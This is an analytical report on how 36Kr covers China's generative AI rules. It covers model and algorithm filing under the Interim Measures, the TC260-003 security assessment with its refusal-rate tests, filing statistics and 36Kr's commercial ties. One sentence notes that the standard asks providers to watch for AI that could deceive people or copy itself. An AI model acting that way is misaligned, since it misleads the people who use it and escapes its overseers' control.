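# 36Kr's reporting on China's generative AI rules and model filing

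## What 36Kr publishes and which AI rules it covers

36Kr (36氪) is a Beijing company that publishes technology and business news and commentary, and sells advertising and marketing services to the kinds of company it writes about. Its AI coverage includes China's rules on generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Three sets of these rules govern whether and how a product reaches the Chinese public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, set out providers' basic duties. Model filing is an official review of a service before launch. The labelling rules require marks on AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads on all three.

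### The company

36Kr's website opened in December 2010. The company's shares have traded on the US exchange Nasdaq since November 2019, and since May 2024 on its lower tier, the Nasdaq Capital Market. In its *Form 20-F* for 2025, the annual report that the listing requires, 36Kr reports 36.8 million followers across its own site and app and its accounts on platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin. This total adds up the followers of each account, so it presumably counts some people more than once. The company describes its users as mainly entrepreneurs, investors and other people in the "New Economy", its term for businesses that grow through new technology and new business models.

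36Kr's revenue in 2025 was RMB227.9 million (US$32.6 million), 78.8% of it from advertising. The rest came from subscriptions sold to investment firms and from business services: marketing campaigns, events, consulting, and custom market research for companies and government agencies. Regional governments also pay 36Kr to present their local conditions and policies to investors. At the end of 2025 the company had 127 salespeople. Its content team has 98 people, including 42 writers.

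AI companies have become important to this business. 36Kr (2026) reported that its revenue rose by a third in the first half of 2026, to RMB124.6 million. Advertising made up 83% of that, and the number of advertisers grew from 226 to 407 in a year. The company attributed the growth in advertising to "surging demand from the AI sector", which includes the firms that must file their models with the CAC. Favourable news about an AI product can therefore reach the site by an editorial or a commercial route, and a reader has to look at who wrote it to tell which. 36Kr states that its writers choose their topics and do their research independently, and these figures don't prove that an advertiser has shaped any given article.

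36Kr is also exposed to penalties from the CAC, the regulator whose rules it reports on. Chinese law requires internet news services to hold a CAC licence, which 36Kr does not have. 36Kr says it cannot currently apply because applicants need a state-owned shareholder. The CAC could impose a small fine of RMB10,000 to RMB30,000 or, more seriously, order 36Kr to stop the operations concerned. It has suspended the online content of other companies that lacked a licence, though 36Kr reports no warning or material penalty of its own. 36Kr also screens everything on its platform with an automated filter, using a keyword list it updates as regulations change, and editors then review staff and outside articles by hand. This does not establish that 36Kr has softened any particular story about the CAC, but it is a good reason not to read an absence of criticism as agreement.

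### Kinds of text

36Kr published 165,452 items in 2025, or about 450 a day. Divided among 42 writers, that would be nearly eleven items each per day. Original reporting can therefore be only a small part of the total, and items cited as "according to 36Kr" differ greatly in how much weight they deserve.

Staff articles come closest to expressing 36Kr's own views. A staff writer picks the subject, gathers the information and drafts the piece, and editors review its quality and the opinions in it. The judgement is still one writer's, and some of it may come from the people the writer interviewed. The column In-depth Kr (深氪) runs long business analyses, and a WeChat account called The Emergence of Intelligence (智能涌现) follows the AI industry. 36Kr cites its January 2013 coverage of ByteDance, later the owner of TikTok, as an example of its reporting and says it was the first outlet to cover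 the company.

36Kr's Flash Updates (快讯) column consists of short notices, often with the phrase "36Kr has learned". They are useful for establishing what day 36Kr circulated a piece of news. They have little room for judgement, and readers can't tell from the phrase whether a reporter phoned someone or an editor read a press release.

The daily digest 8点1氪, which the company calls "A Kr-uarter Past Eight" in English, is a morning briefing on the previous 24 hours, drawn from other outlets' reports. When it mentions a new AI rule, the accuracy of the item depends on the outlet that first reported it, and its inclusion shows only that 36Kr's editors thought it mattered to people in business.

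Outside columnists and publications supply a good deal of 36Kr's longer material. 36Kr has worked with more than 2,200 such providers, including other media, research institutions and individual commentators with a following. It names the source of each piece and keeps the right to select and edit. Two columnists can take opposite sides on the same regulation, because editors choose arguments they think are worth printing, whether or not 36Kr has a view of its own.

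Company-supplied articles, labelled 时氪分享 (分享 means "share"), carry a company's own announcements. They are weak evidence of an official approval, because the company that benefits from the news writes the text and chooses when to release it, and the label doesn't show that anyone at 36Kr checked the claim. The company also has good reason to present a compulsory step as a distinction. Firms seldom announce that an application has stalled, so a run of these articles will make the process look quicker and smoother than it is. The CAC's published list of services that have completed filing is better evidence. The articles are more useful as evidence of marketing, because they show that the company expected customers or investors to care about the approval.

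36Kr Research Institute, the company's research arm, publishes industry reports under the 36Kr name. In November 2025 it published *2025年中国大模型行业发展研究报告*, a study of China's large-model industry with iFlytek, ByteDance and Alibaba as case studies. The report lists safety governance as one of four parts of national policy, along with innovation, stronger foundations and demand from practical applications. It treats large models as a strategic support for China's technological self-reliance and describes the policy system as giving the industry a stable setting in which to develop. Unlike a columnist's piece, the report represents an institutional position. But 36Kr sells custom research to companies and governments, so it matters who commissioned any report of this type.

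The evidence on 36Kr's coverage of the rules comes from its websites and published reports, not its WeChat accounts, videos or paid subscriber material.

### Algorithm filing, model filing and registration

Articles about AI launches in China often mention three procedures that sound alike. Which one applies depends first on whether the service is offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the official text of the Interim Measures, covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China. It does not cover a company or university that develops or uses the technology without offering it to that public. A provider of a public service must file if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people (the "public-opinion test"). In practice, nearly all public-facing chatbots and image generators meet this test, not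 just news and social media products, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise based this finding on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Some of the industry insiders whose accounts Bit Wise collected thought the test could also cover products meant only for business customers.

Algorithm filing, the oldest of the procedures, dates from March 2022, when rules on recommendation algorithms (the software that decides what a feed shows next) took effect. A provider that meets the public-opinion test has ten working days from the start of its service to enter its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report in an online CAC system. Because the deadline falls after launch, the drafters seem to have intended a record rather than a permit. The Guangzhou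 Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local guide for companies to all three procedures, applies the duty to any firm that serves users in China with recommendation algorithms, but the underlying article limits it to providers that meet the public-opinion test. Later rules on "deep synthesis", a category that largely overlaps with generative AI, extended algorithm filing to firms that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for the consumer app and once for its business products.

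Model filing is much more demanding. A company that offers the public a chatbot running on its own model must complete it before launch. The company carries out a security assessment, which checks its training data, the model's outputs and the questions the model refuses, and applies to the cyberspace office of its province. Officials there examine the documents and test the model. If they are satisfied, they pass the case to the CAC, which reviews it again and issues a filing number. The Interim Measures do not set out this procedure. Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing under the 2022 rules, and the regulators built model filing alongside algorithm filing. As one lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

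Registration (登记) is for an app or feature that calls a model someone else has already filed, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. It applies only if the service is open to the public and meets the public-opinion test. For example, a retailer that adds a shopping assistant running on a filed DeepSeek model would register only the assistant, because DeepSeek has already filed the model. Registration is simpler than filing. According to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, the applicant does not have to submit a security assessment report and receives a launch number instead of a filing number.

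A company can be subject to more than one of these. According to Bit Wise, firms typically complete algorithm filing first, and many products need no further filing. The authorities treat algorithm filing largely as a formality, so a start-up can truthfully announce that it has completed a CAC filing even if no official has tested its model.

### One word, several translations

36Kr's English edition at eu.36kr.com carries translations of articles from the Chinese site. An article and its translation are one piece of evidence, and where a point hangs on the wording, the Chinese text decides it. (Two other foreign sites, kr-asia.com in Singapore and 36kr.jp in Japan, belong to 36Kr Global Holding, an associate in which another investor took 51% in 2019.)

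The term 备案, literally "to put on record", causes the most trouble. It is used for both algorithm filing and model filing, and English writers translate it in at least three ways. The state news agency Xinhua uses "filed" in *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), which gives the total at the end of March that year. Three months later the total had reached 439, but MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) calls these services "registered" and the 233 apps that had gone through the lighter local procedure "recorded". MLex's "registered" therefore means the same as Xinhua's "filed", while Xinhua uses "registration" for the local procedure. The trade publication Gasgoo's report on a carmaker's in-vehicle model in June 2026, *Changan's Self-Developed Tianshu Large Model Passes National AI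 Filing Approval*, uses both "filing" and "approval" in its headline and describes the result as regulatory clearance.

The different translations reflect a disagreement about what the procedure is. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese regulation quoted by Bit Wise, reports lawyers' observation that many firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence on model filing favours Sheehan. Lawyers told Bit Wise that providers open test accounts for officials before launch and adjust the model repeatedly until the CAC is satisfied with its behaviour. No provider formally fails, but one whose model falls short changes it and tries again, which may take a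 long time.

Those interviews date from the spring of 2024, and the sources contradicted one another on some points, including whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the paperwork. In Guangdong, according to the Guangzhou guide, the provincial office does test models, and a second technical review follows at the national level. "Approval" therefore fairly describes model filing, even though it is a loose translation of 备案. The word is too strong for algorithm filing.

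## 2023: the Interim Measures and the first approved public launches

### The April draft

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and while Chinese companies were hurrying to offer similar products. The draft would have made providers responsible for whatever their models produced and set strict requirements for training data. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked specialists for *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* whether a company could comply and still offer a service people would want to use.

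The worry had a technical basis. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and it sometimes produces fluent falsehoods. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), required generated content to be true and accurate. Providers also had to guarantee that their training data was truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, though the data for a large model includes more web pages than any staff could read. If a model gave a forbidden answer, the provider had to filter it out and also retrain the model within three months so that the answer would not come back.

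The draft also required content to reflect "socialist core values". Jane Cai of the *South China Morning Post* reported that developers would have to learn to "dance with shackles". The law firm Han Kun (2023) read the draft's scope as very wide, covering providers outside China as well as inside it. The evidence for what companies told the CAC is indirect. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, inferred the likely content of their comments from public statements that industry figures and lawyers made before the consultation closed on 10 May.

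### What changed in July

The CAC adopted the final version at an internal meeting on 23 May, 13 days after the consultation closed, according to the official text. It published the rules on 13 July, once six other bodies had agreed to them, including the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency) and the ministries responsible for science and industry. The April draft had come from the CAC alone. Ministries with an interest in growth may have pushed for softer wording, though the dates don't show who asked for which changes.

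The timing favoured companies. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* reports that the rules came after Beijing had signalled an end to its long crackdown on technology firms, whose help it wanted in a slow economic recovery. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, called the text "much-more-supportive-than-expected" on the day the rules came out.

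| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Services to the public only; Article 2 exempts research and internal use |
| Outputs | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
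| Filing | Security assessment and algorithm filing before any public launch | Article 17 requires both only if the service meets the public-opinion test |
| Penalties, where no other law sets one | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension or termination of the service and a fine of RMB10,000 to RMB100,000 | Article 21 allows warnings, public criticism and correction orders, then suspension |

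The change in scope mattered most to companies that had no product yet. Han Kun's article-by-article comparison shows that the CAC deleted the word 研发, "research and develop", from the start of Article 2. Under the April wording, a firm could not be sure that a model still in development was outside the rules, and the final text removed that doubt. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, write that the revision left model development and internal use outside the rules.

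The CAC now required providers to try to make outputs and training data accurate, rather than guarantee it. A provider is not in breach just because its chatbot gets a date wrong, and a developer doesn't have to vouch for every page it trains on. The CAC also dropped the three-month deadline for retraining, although retraining remains one of the remedies a provider must use. Article 4 still prohibits content that incites subversion or undermines national unity, whatever measures the provider has taken. Training data must still come from lawful sources, and its use must respect intellectual property and the rules on personal information.

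Article 17 narrowed the filing duty to services that meet the public-opinion test, but this spared few chatbots because nearly all of them meet it. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* predicted that filing would burden small firms more than large ones, because the paperwork takes staff away from fixing bugs and releasing new versions. It cited an estimate that small companies and start-ups made up 44.2% of the companies that had filed algorithms.

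Article 17 also omits the draft's word "before". The draft required the assessment and filing before a company served the public, but the final article refers to the algorithm-filing rules, whose deadline falls after launch. A company reading only the published law could therefore have concluded that it was free to launch first and file later, though the events of August showed that this was wrong.

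PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) interprets the removal of fines and termination as a sign that regulators prefer to guide companies to correct themselves before punishing them. The fine was too small to trouble a company like Baidu, so removing the threat of permanent closure mattered more, particularly to a start-up with one product. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* points out that regulators can still impose fines under related laws, and the Personal Information Protection Law allows up to RMB50 million or 5% of annual turnover in serious cases. The same analysis notes that the CAC has a new power to have other agencies take "technical measures" against a service from abroad that breaks the rules.

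According to Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services*, the final text dropped two smaller provisions, a restriction on profiling users and a requirement to verify their real identities. Removing the profiling restriction makes it easier to personalise a chatbot. Removing the identity requirement made less difference than it seems to, because China's Cybersecurity Law already requires real-name checks for many online services.

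### Apple removes the chatbots

Two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-style services from its Chinese app store. Using data from the Chinese app-analytics firm Qimai, Shen dates the removal to Tuesday 1 August in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, the Han Kun lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023) give the date as 31 July and the number of apps as nearly 100. They don't name Apple, referring only to a leading app store operator.

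The notice they quote told developers that their apps lacked the licences required to operate in China, including one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It referred developers to the existing rules on deep synthesis, so the removals did not depend on the Interim Measures. A developer who had taken the July text as a sign that regulation was easing could still suddenly lose its main way to reach iPhone users.

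At least two kinds of apps were affected. Some passed their users' questions to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, and it is hard to see how they could have complied. Others were Chinese products, including Spark, a chatbot from the speech-technology company iFlytek (9to5Mac, 2023). TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023) warned of mixed signals to developers who were trying to follow the rules. That seems fair for iFlytek, whose application to open Spark to the public was, by one account, still pending at the end of August.

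### Eight approvals or eleven

The first approvals became public late on 30 August, and companies began opening their chatbots within hours. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists eight organisations. Five are in Beijing: Baidu with Ernie Bot, ByteDance with its Yunque model, the start-ups Zhipu AI and Baichuan, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with Zidong Taichu. The other three are in Shanghai: the image-recognition company SenseTime, the start-up MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

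Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* gives a count of eleven instead. Global Times gave the same number, citing another Chinese news site, and said that Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek had reportedly won approval too. None of those three companies has its headquarters in Beijing or Shanghai. Applications go through provincial offices, so the count of eight most likely covers only those two cities, while the count of eleven covers the whole country.

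The accounts still disagree about iFlytek. Yicai's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs* describes iFlytek and Alibaba as applicants still waiting. The brokerage Zheshang Securities, in a note that Yicai carried, also counted eight and expected iFlytek, Alibaba and the security company 360 to be approved next. Eight is the safer figure for 31 August because the accounts agree on all eight names.

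The counts are also confusing because approval and launch were separate events. Zheshang Securities reported that three of the eight were open to everyone. DW's *China: Tech giant Baidu leads rollout of AI chatbots* (2023) lists them as Baidu, Baichuan and Zhipu, and Yicai adds SenseTime.

### 36Kr's account of the approvals

36Kr treated the approvals as a market opening. Its report, by Su Jianxun, Deng Yongyi and Shang En, is available in English as KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*. KrASIA adapts 36Kr's articles as well as translating them, so its editors may be responsible for some of the wording and omissions.

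According to the report, the eight organisations could now launch products to the public before their competitors, which would help them win market share, especially within China. The only person it cites on the value of approval is Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive. Ernie Bot had been open only to invited testers since 16 March, and Li argued that a public launch would let Baidu collect feedback from many more users and improve the model faster. This is plausible, since people's questions and complaints show developers where a chatbot fails. But the other seven organisations gained the same opportunity, and the article gives no estimate of how many users or how much revenue it might bring.

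For the other companies, the article mostly describes products. Zhipu had a consumer app and was working with large internet companies and state-backed enterprises on business uses. Wang Xiaochuan, who founded the search company Sogou, had set up Baichuan that year, and it had just announced a 53-billion-parameter model for corporate users. MiniMax had a virtual chat app called Glow and, according to a Reuters figure the article repeats, was valued at more than US$1.2 billion after raising more than US$250 million in June. Approval presumably meant different things to these companies, since MiniMax needed permission to reach consumers, while Baichuan could also use it to reassure corporate buyers. The article does not discuss this difference.

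The article says that Baidu's model had taken first place in more than ten authoritative international evaluations, but it doesn't name any of them. Global Times published a nearly identical sentence, which suggests that both drew on Baidu's publicity.

The article covers the regulation in less detail than the companies. Its timeline has two entries, the April draft and a list of 41 deep-synthesis algorithms that the CAC released on 20 June. It omits the July text and the date the rules took effect, and it describes content accuracy as a central requirement of the April draft without mentioning that the CAC had since softened it. A reader would think the eight had met a stricter standard than the one in force. The article also doesn't follow up on Ernie Bot's inclusion in the June list. Baidu kept its waiting list for another ten weeks, which is good evidence that algorithm filing alone did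 not permit a full public launch.

DW covered the same launches with a very different emphasis, warning in its opening lines that the chatbots would be "subject to extreme censorship on certain topics". The English version of 36Kr's report attributes the long wait to official caution and a comprehensive review, and does not mention what the chatbots must refuse to discuss. For 36Kr's readers, the omission mattered as much practically as politically, because a founder planning a chatbot has to build and test those refusals before applying. 36Kr's optimism was not unusual, as the experts in China Daily (2023), a state newspaper, also called the approvals a key move for technological progress and commercialisation.

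Yicai's report is more useful for understanding why approval mattered. It says that Chinese developers had launched almost 80 models with more than a billion parameters. About one in ten therefore had permission to open to the public at the end of August, and this scarcity gave the first group its advantage.

### The lead shortens

The advantage over Alibaba lasted two weeks, until the company opened its model Tongyi Qianwen to the public on 13 September with the authorities' approval, Caixin reported in *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023). Other organisations, including the phone maker Oppo and Zhejiang University, were already building on the model, so the late approval had not kept Alibaba out of the business market.

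Baichuan also began selling to businesses on 25 September, when it opened an API for its new model, Baichuan2-53B. Huanqiu's *百川智能发布闭源大模型* (2023) describes Baichuan as one of the first companies to complete filing. Its move from approval to sales fits 36Kr's account of approval as a route to revenue, though Baichuan had been targeting corporate customers before it was approved.

Further groups followed in November 2023 and January 2024. TMTPost counts the January group, with 14 models, as the third. The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles* lists the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI companies 4Paradigm and 01.AI in that group, and puts the total at more than 40 models approved in six months. That is over thirty more than the original eight launched in August. The same article places Alibaba in the first group, which Caixin's report contradicts.

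## 2024 to 2026: model filing as a routine condition of launch

### From first contact to filing number

The Interim Measures do not describe the filing procedure, so a company that wanted to launch a chatbot in August 2023 had to learn it from officials. Later applicants could read published accounts, the most detailed of which is *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a compliance handbook that a team called 智情日参 compiled around the end of 2025 with support from a Beijing law society. It describes one national procedure with local variations, which matter most at the start of the process.

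The company first contacts its provincial cyberspace office, or the municipal one in Beijing and Shanghai. In Beijing it emails a preliminary form and a description of the model, then waits its turn for a test at the office. Only a company whose model passes receives the filing form, so a weak model can fail before the company formally applies. Guangdong also holds a preliminary test, which two or three of the company's product, compliance and algorithm staff attend.

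The application itself has six core documents:

- the filing form
- the security assessment report
- the agreement that users accept
- the rules for the workers who label training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

Some offices ask for additional material, such as proof of where the training data came from. The company stamps and binds the paper copies, which must match the electronic ones exactly.

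The company also provides two kinds of working test accounts, according to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau. One kind has the company's extra moderation switched on, as it is for customers, and the other has it switched off. A keyword filter can block a forbidden answer before the user sees it, so the unmoderated accounts let officials check whether the model would have written that answer. Guangdong asks for ten of each.

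Once the provincial office is satisfied with the documents and the model, the CAC brings in experts, consults the industry and public security authorities, and runs its own tests. A model that fails at this stage has to go through filing again, while one that passes receives a number and a place on the public list. Beijing requires services already running to display the name and filing number of the model they use, as 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports.

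Officials have not published what they ask the models, and their testing is much less well documented than the company's own assessment. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 agreed that politically and legally sensitive content came first, and some said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies.

### What the security assessment measures

The assessment follows a technical standard, TC260-003, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), which the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued on 29 February 2024. The standard isn't a law, but a provider that files has to carry out the assessment and submit the results. At least six of the eight organisations approved in August 2023, the first to complete the process, helped draft the standard that later applicants would have to meet. They were Baidu, Baichuan, Zhipu, SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

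The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to pornography and false information, and nine are forms of discrimination. The others cover commercial offences, harm to people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine. To test the model's answers, a provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. The blocked-keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries. The provider then draws samples and scores them.

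| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers, judged separately by people, by keywords and by a classifier | 1,000 questions each | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
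| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Suppose a start-up tests a new chatbot using the minimum sample sizes. Its staff read 4,000 items of training data and may find problems in no more than 160. They also put 1,000 test questions to the model and may mark no more than 100 answers as unsafe. The chatbot then refuses 297 of the 300 forbidden questions (99%). But because the developers have told it to avoid anything about ethnic minorities or modern history, it also refuses 36 of the 300 legitimate questions (12%) and fails. After they loosen the instructions, it refuses 288 forbidden questions (96%) and 13 legitimate ones (4.3%), and passes both tests.

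The last test is the hardest to pass by caution alone, because the model must answer questions about China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and national heroes. Wrong answers on these subjects are also the most dangerous for the company. A chatbot that refused to answer every political question would fail, so the developer has to teach it acceptable answers, which takes more work than adding to a list of banned words.

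A 90% pass mark for answers is less lenient than it looks. A model can pass while giving unsafe answers to one test question in ten, but the questions are meant to provoke such answers, and the standard defines generated content as the model's raw output, before any filter. The company can still filter out some of the unsafe answers.

The standard recommends sizes for the question banks and the keyword list, but its pass marks are mandatory. Missing a requirement does not automatically end the process, because a provider can report that it meets the standard in part, explain why, and set out a plan to comply. Local offices can be stricter. The standard recommends 100 keywords for each type of discrimination, but according to the compliance handbook, Guangdong requires at least 200 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups.

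The main weakness is that the company writes the questions, draws the sample and marks the answers. Three managers, including the company's legal representative, sign the report, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but the company can still write easy questions. The handbook lists reports that lack substance or contradict the facts among the common mistakes, so the officials' own tests are an important check.

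Under the standard, providers should also watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These dangers are not named among the 31 risks, and no pass mark applies to them. A filing number is therefore evidence about a model's content, but little evidence about what the model could help a determined user do.

A national standard with almost the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is now the reference for the assessment. The handbook came out after that date, and its account of Guangdong's requirements still includes the 10,000 keywords and the 31 risks.

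### Twelve hundred services

The CAC had accepted 190 services by August 2024 and 346 by 31 March 2025. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) gives the totals for 1 November 2025, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025. MLex also reports the additions during 2025, and subtracting them gives the totals for the end of 2024. The most recent figures come from a CAC notice of 20 November 2026, carried in 千龙网's *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

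| Date | Services filed | Apps and features registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registration has grown faster than filing, adding 520 entries in the first ten months of 2026 compared with 497. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that the CAC's notice for March and April listed 72 filings and 49 registrations. The notice for September and October listed 133 filings and 224 registrations.

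The kinds of applicant have changed too. In November 2025 the first products from foreign companies passed: a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant in Beijing, and assistants from Tesla and Volvo in Shanghai. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), the Mercedes product uses ByteDance's Skylark model. It still went through full filing, probably because Mercedes had adapted the model. A company that fine-tunes another company's filed model has to file the result as its own. The latest group includes three services that run on the phone itself and one designed for human-like interaction.

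These totals don't show how many applicants gave up or are still waiting, because the CAC publishes only its acceptances. They also don't show whether filing became easier, since a growing industry would produce more filings even if each took as much work as before.

### Whether the burden fell

Compliance clearly became easier for companies that build on someone else's model. Such a company only has to register its product, and by 2026 it could choose from hundreds of filed models. Registration still requires it to supply blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts, and the provincial office still tests the product. But a small firm no longer needs to vet billions of words of training data to put a homework helper online. The lighter process no longer applies once the firm retrains or fine-tunes the model, which the compliance handbook says companies often miss.

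The evidence is more mixed for companies that train their own models. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing has the most filed services, with 325 by late October 2026, so a shorter wait there affects about a quarter of the national total. However, the two-month figure is the city's own, announced at a press conference promoting its digital economy. If it counts from formal submission, it excludes the queue for the preliminary test.

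They would leave out most of the company's work as well. The handbook allows about five months before submission: one to sort and clean data, two to train and evaluate the model, and two to add filters and fine-tune it. Much of this is development a company would do anyway, but some of it, such as writing questions for the model to refuse, exists mainly because of the filing rules. For a start-up with a few months of money left, the preparation may matter more than the official wait.

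In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, promised to improve the filing process and lower companies' costs. A lawyer had told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering full filing only for high-risk models. The handbook, written more than a year later, still describes full filing for any company that offers its own model to the public and meets the public-opinion test. Developers gained clearer instructions and, at least in Beijing, a shorter wait, but the test seems to have changed little.

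Enforcement in 2025 suggests that many smaller operators were not yet complying with the rule. Inspectors in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative AI without filing or registration, and gave them a deadline to comply. In Shanghai, officials opened cases against three websites that had restored AI features they had been ordered to remove. This was the first time the city had used the Interim Measures to punish anyone. According to the handbook, a trial open to the general public counts as a public service, so a start-up can't use an open beta to gather users while its filing is pending.

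### What a filing number is worth after launch

Local governments now pay companies for filing their models, which the law already requires. Jiaxing, a city near Shanghai, and Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area each give RMB1 million for a filed model. Shanghai's Xuhui district offers up to RMB5 million per company for filings and registrations together. Hangzhou pays up to RMB500,000, based on what the company spent on model testing and related costs. That limit may indicate how much companies spend, though officials may have set it for other reasons.

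The subsidies also reach buyers. Xiamen covers up to 30% of what a company pays for a filed model, capped at RMB2 million a year, and Dongguan has set aside up to RMB15 million in vouchers for firms that build on one. A developer without a filing number is therefore at a disadvantage in selling to businesses, even if its product never reaches the public and the law may not require it to file. TC260-003 has a similar effect because it directs providers that build on another company's foundation model to use one that the authorities have on file. This rules out an unfiled foreign model, even if it is free.

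Filing may also matter to companies that want to go public. On 17 June 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree, the Shanghai Stock Exchange issued guidelines for large-model companies applying to list on its technology board, the STAR Market, under its fifth listing standard. That standard, used mainly by drug developers, has no profit test and is meant for companies whose main product needs state approval. For a company with a public chatbot, model filing is the closest equivalent to a drug approval.

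All this gives companies more reason to announce a filing than they had in 2023, when the main benefit was an early start. Customers now learn from the announcement that they can claim a subsidy and build on the model without breaking the rules. The announcement is less useful as a sign of quality, since more than 1,200 other services have also filed.

### Filing in 36Kr's research

In May 2024, 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that about 45% of them, or around 137, had completed filing, according to Bit Wise. Sixty of the models came from academic institutions, some of which probably never meant to offer a public service, so the unfiled share is not a failure rate. If none of the 60 had filed, the share among the rest would be about 56%. The estimate is still useful because the official list doesn't give the total number of models, and so can't show how many existed without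 permission to open to the public, whatever the reason.

The 36Kr Research Institute's November 2025 study covers filing in much less detail. It divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into three periods, with a turn to safety and responsibility in the latest, from 2023 to 2025. A table lists eight major policies and what each did for large models. Filing appears once, in the entry on the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms. The entry on the Interim Measures credits them with a world-leading framework for governing generative AI and mentions requirements on algorithms, safety and content. It omits model filing, although more than 600 services had completed it by then. A founder who relied on the table would not learn that a chatbot needs a filing number before it can launch.

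The Institute also scores large-model companies on 25 indicators, including developer numbers, benchmark results, revenue and patents, but none measures regulatory approval. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, since the study compares leading companies and an indicator on which they all score the same doesn't help rank them. In August 2023, 36Kr's reporters could treat approval as a competitive advantage because so few companies had it. Two years later, it had become an entry requirement for companies of this size.

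That argument is weaker for the start-ups and foreign entrants that make up much of 36Kr's intended audience. The time and cost of filing can determine whether they train a model or rent one, and whether they sell to consumers. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that the stricter requirements for public products might push companies towards business customers, or towards launching abroad first. The Institute finds that business and government customers have become the main source of revenue, which it attributes to their firm demand and ability to pay, and to consumers' reluctance to pay. Those are probably the larger causes, but the Institute never considers in its study whether the filing rules also had an effect.

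In the study, the Institute presents compliance mostly as a selling point. It says that state-owned enterprises and government bodies demand very high standards of security and compliance from suppliers, and lists compliance among the strengths that protect iFlytek's business with them. It expects companies to move from obeying outside rules to building safety into their models, and expects China's approach to governance to serve as an example to other countries. The study includes no example of a company that a rule delayed or stopped.

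In the closing pages, the Institute lists the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that shares its staff and leadership with the CAC, among the government bodies it has advised. It also says that 36Kr and its affiliates may own shares in the companies discussed, or seek to sell them financial services. The analysts declare that no third party influenced their conclusions, and nothing in the text disproves that. Still, a research group that has worked for the regulator and may do business with the companies has little incentive to investigate how well the filing system works.

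## 2025 and 2026: labels on AI-generated content

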